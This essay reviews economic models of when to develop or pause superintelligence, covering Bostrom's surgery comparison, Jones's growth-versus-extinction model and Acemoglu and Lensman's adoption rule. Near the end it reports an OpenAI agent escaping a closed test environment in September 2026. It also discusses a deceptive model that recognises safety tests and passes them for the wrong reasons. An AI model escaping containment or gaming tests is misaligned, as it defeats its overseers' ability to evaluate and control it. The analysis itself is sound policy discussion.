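In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the paper measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He thinks that if most people were asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would wonder why anyone was asking.

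This is a guess, since Häggström did not survey anyone, but Bostrom accepts a similar point. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or live twice as long. One version of the timing model allows for this by making each extra year of life worth less than the one before. But the allowance is small. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch superintelligence in that version is still when the risk of extinction is 21%.

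Jan Kulveit, another critic of Bostrom's paper, added that people want their children to have good lives and do not want the world to end. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours waiting, but replied that people also care about their parents, which favours hurrying. These two concerns could roughly cancel out, but no similar concern offsets the desire for the world to continue, and Bostrom left that desire for later work.

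The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, and here the patients are everyone on Earth. Häggström thinks requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Responding to a similar complaint, Bostrom said that working out what is in people's interest does not settle who should decide, just as a patient can use a doctor's estimate and still refuse the operation. His reply defends the calculation but does not give any company the right to act on it.

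Häggström and Kulveit fear that readers will remember the surgery comparison and forget the assumptions. Bostrom conceded that this could happen. The paper states that its analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. But it also calls surgery the appropriate comparison for developing superintelligence, without repeating that the comparison applies only to the interests of people now alive.

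Several readers objected that researchers might find ways to slow ageing without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of existing AI. Bostrom agrees that this would favour a longer wait. If people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. But the paper does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so it does not show how much longer to wait.

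Another reader pointed out that extinction may not be the worst outcome, since a few people who controlled superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The model leaves out this possibility, and including it would strengthen the case for waiting if the extra time made such servitude less likely.

### Economic growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2024) asks when a society should use AI that makes it richer but might also destroy it. In the model, each year of use speeds up economic growth and carries the same small chance of extinction.

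Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. In the first year, the gain is worth 10% of a year's consumption. The expected loss from the extinction risk is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, so using AI is worthwhile.

How long people should continue using AI depends on how quickly extra wealth loses value to them. If every doubling of consumption is worth the same, they should use AI for 40 years, by which time they would be about 55 times richer and would have taken a 33% risk of extinction. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk. Jones likewise finds that the best choice is very sensitive to this assumption.

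Jones finds that people should accept much more risk of extinction if AI reduces deaths as well as raising incomes. Someone with three cars gains little from a fourth, but another healthy year of life may matter as much as the last. The case for hurrying is therefore mainly medical, since people in rich countries would have little reason to accept even a few per cent chance of extinction just to become richer.

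In Jones's basic model, a pause would gain nothing because the yearly risk never falls. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had searched for the best choice only among similar ones. In the corrected version, pausing is best in some cases.

### When faster growth calls for slower adoption

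In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study how quickly industries should adopt a new technology that might prove harmful. In their model, some industries cannot go back to the old technology if a disaster occurs. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely.

Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually happen, and that if it is going to happen, it has about a 10% chance of doing so each year. After ten years without a disaster, they should lower their estimate from 20% to about 8%. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual, starting in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and speeding up as confidence grows.

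They also find that a technology with faster growth may deserve slower adoption. In a simplified form of their rule, an industry should adopt the technology if the yearly damage after a disaster would be less than L times the industry's output:

L = 1 + (ρ − g) × [(1 − k)/h − k/(ρ − g₀)]

- ρ is the discount rate, for example 5%.
- g is the growth rate of the new technology, and g₀ is that of the old one, for example 1%.
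- k is what the industry would produce with the old technology, as a share of what it produces with the new one, for example a half.
- h is the yearly chance of a disaster that leaves the industry unable to switch back, for example 0.5%.

With these values, the bracket equals 0.5/0.005 − 0.5/0.04 = 87.5. If the new technology grows by 2% a year, L is 1 + 0.03 × 87.5, or about 3.6. If it grows by 4% a year, L is about 1.9, so fewer industries should adopt it.

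One reason is that a more capable system does more harm when somebody misuses it, and an industry that cannot switch back suffers that growing harm every year. The other reason is that most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them. Faster growth also widens the new technology's lead over the old one, which can favour adoption in the early years, but in the model the first two effects eventually outweigh this.

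The second reason does not apply to medicine. The households in the model live through the delay and benefit from the growth afterwards, but a patient who dies while waiting gets nothing from later progress. The result also requires that damage grows in proportion to the technology's abilities and exceeds its benefits after a disaster. This could be true of AI that helps people build weapons, but it is less likely for AI that reads X-rays.

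Acemoglu and Lensman therefore offer better support for restricting particular uses than for halting all frontier training. They argue that companies will adopt the technology too quickly because others bear part of the damage. They suggest that governments could tax risky uses or keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk is lower, but such rules would not stop a model from escaping its developer.

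The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how few industries use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this mainly for simplicity, but the case for a pause depends heavily on whether it is true.

### Whether waiting would teach anything

Robin Hanson argues that people learn most about AI by using it. If so, a pause would mostly delay that learning along with the technology. The history of genetically modified crops partly supports this view, since most of the evidence on their safety came from countries where people grew and ate them.

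During a pause on new models, people could keep using the existing ones and researchers could keep studying them, but the researchers might not find dangers that appear only in more capable systems. Bostrom similarly argues that before superintelligence is possible, researchers can only study weaker systems and develop theories. Once a capable enough system exists, he says, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research, which could bring a "safety windfall".

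In one version of the model, researchers reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months after such a system exists, at 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. They remove roughly half the risk in the first 16 months. The best plan is therefore usually to build the system and then wait some months, or at most a few years, before releasing it.

This can even favour faster development. Suppose such a system is ten years away, the risk would be 20% if people launched it today, and research in the meantime reduces the risk by 5% a year. In Bostrom's model, people who could choose when to build the system would build it immediately, then wait 16 months and launch at a risk of about 10.5%. If they instead took the full ten years to build it and then waited the optimal three and a half months or so, the risk would be about 8.3%. Building immediately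 would therefore let them launch about nine years earlier, with roughly two percentage points more risk.

Whether a short wait is worthwhile depends on these rates, which are assumptions. Amodei's proposal runs up to 90 days. If the starting risk is 10%, a wait that long would remove about 2.6 percentage points of risk at the windfall rate of 70% a year, but only 0.13 points at 5% a year. About 0.19% of the population dies in 90 days. For people now alive, the wait is therefore clearly worthwhile if the windfall is real, but slightly harmful if safety research continues at its slower pace.

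The model also treats a system as harmless until launch. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single launch, but expects the reasoning to apply anyway. That is doubtful after September 2026, when an OpenAI agent got out of a closed test environment while the company was still testing it. If a dangerous system can escape during the months meant for studying it, hurrying to build it is much riskier than the model implies. A pause before training would avoid that risk, but researchers would then have only weaker systems to study.

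Researchers can still learn from weaker systems. After the September escape, OpenAI moved its training offline and used its strongest existing models to look for gaps in the new barriers. A longer pause would leave time for more work like this, and existing AI could do some of it.

But waiting would probably help more with known problems than with unknown ones. Engineers already understand a gap in a network and can check whether they have closed it. Supporters of a pause worry most about a model that hides its aims, which might do well on a safety test for the wrong reasons. Methods that work on weaker models may also fail on much more capable ones.

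Even crude tests can be valuable. In another version of Bostrom's model, a system with a 50% risk fails a test half the time, and one with a 5% risk fails it one time in twenty. If people think a system is equally likely to be either kind, their overall estimate of the risk is 27.5%. After the system passes three independent tests, that estimate falls to about 11%. But if a dangerous system can recognise a test and behave well, it will pass as often as a safe one, and people will learn nothing from the three passes. Waiting has value only if it brings information, as in the real-option model of Golden Rice.

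The design of a pause also affects how much people learn. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories, where outsiders would see less of it and the safety research might be worse. If a pause came too early and researchers learned little, people might refuse another one when it would be more useful. A leading company could instead use part of its lead to study its newest model. This would need no new regulator and would end when a competitor caught up. But Bostrom notes that the leaders are only a few months ahead, so their lead would allow a short pause at most.

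Even good tests help only if their results can delay a launch. In Bostrom's model, the decision-maker waits when a system keeps failing tests and launches early when it keeps passing them. But a company that expects its competitors to launch anyway has a strong reason to launch despite a bad result.
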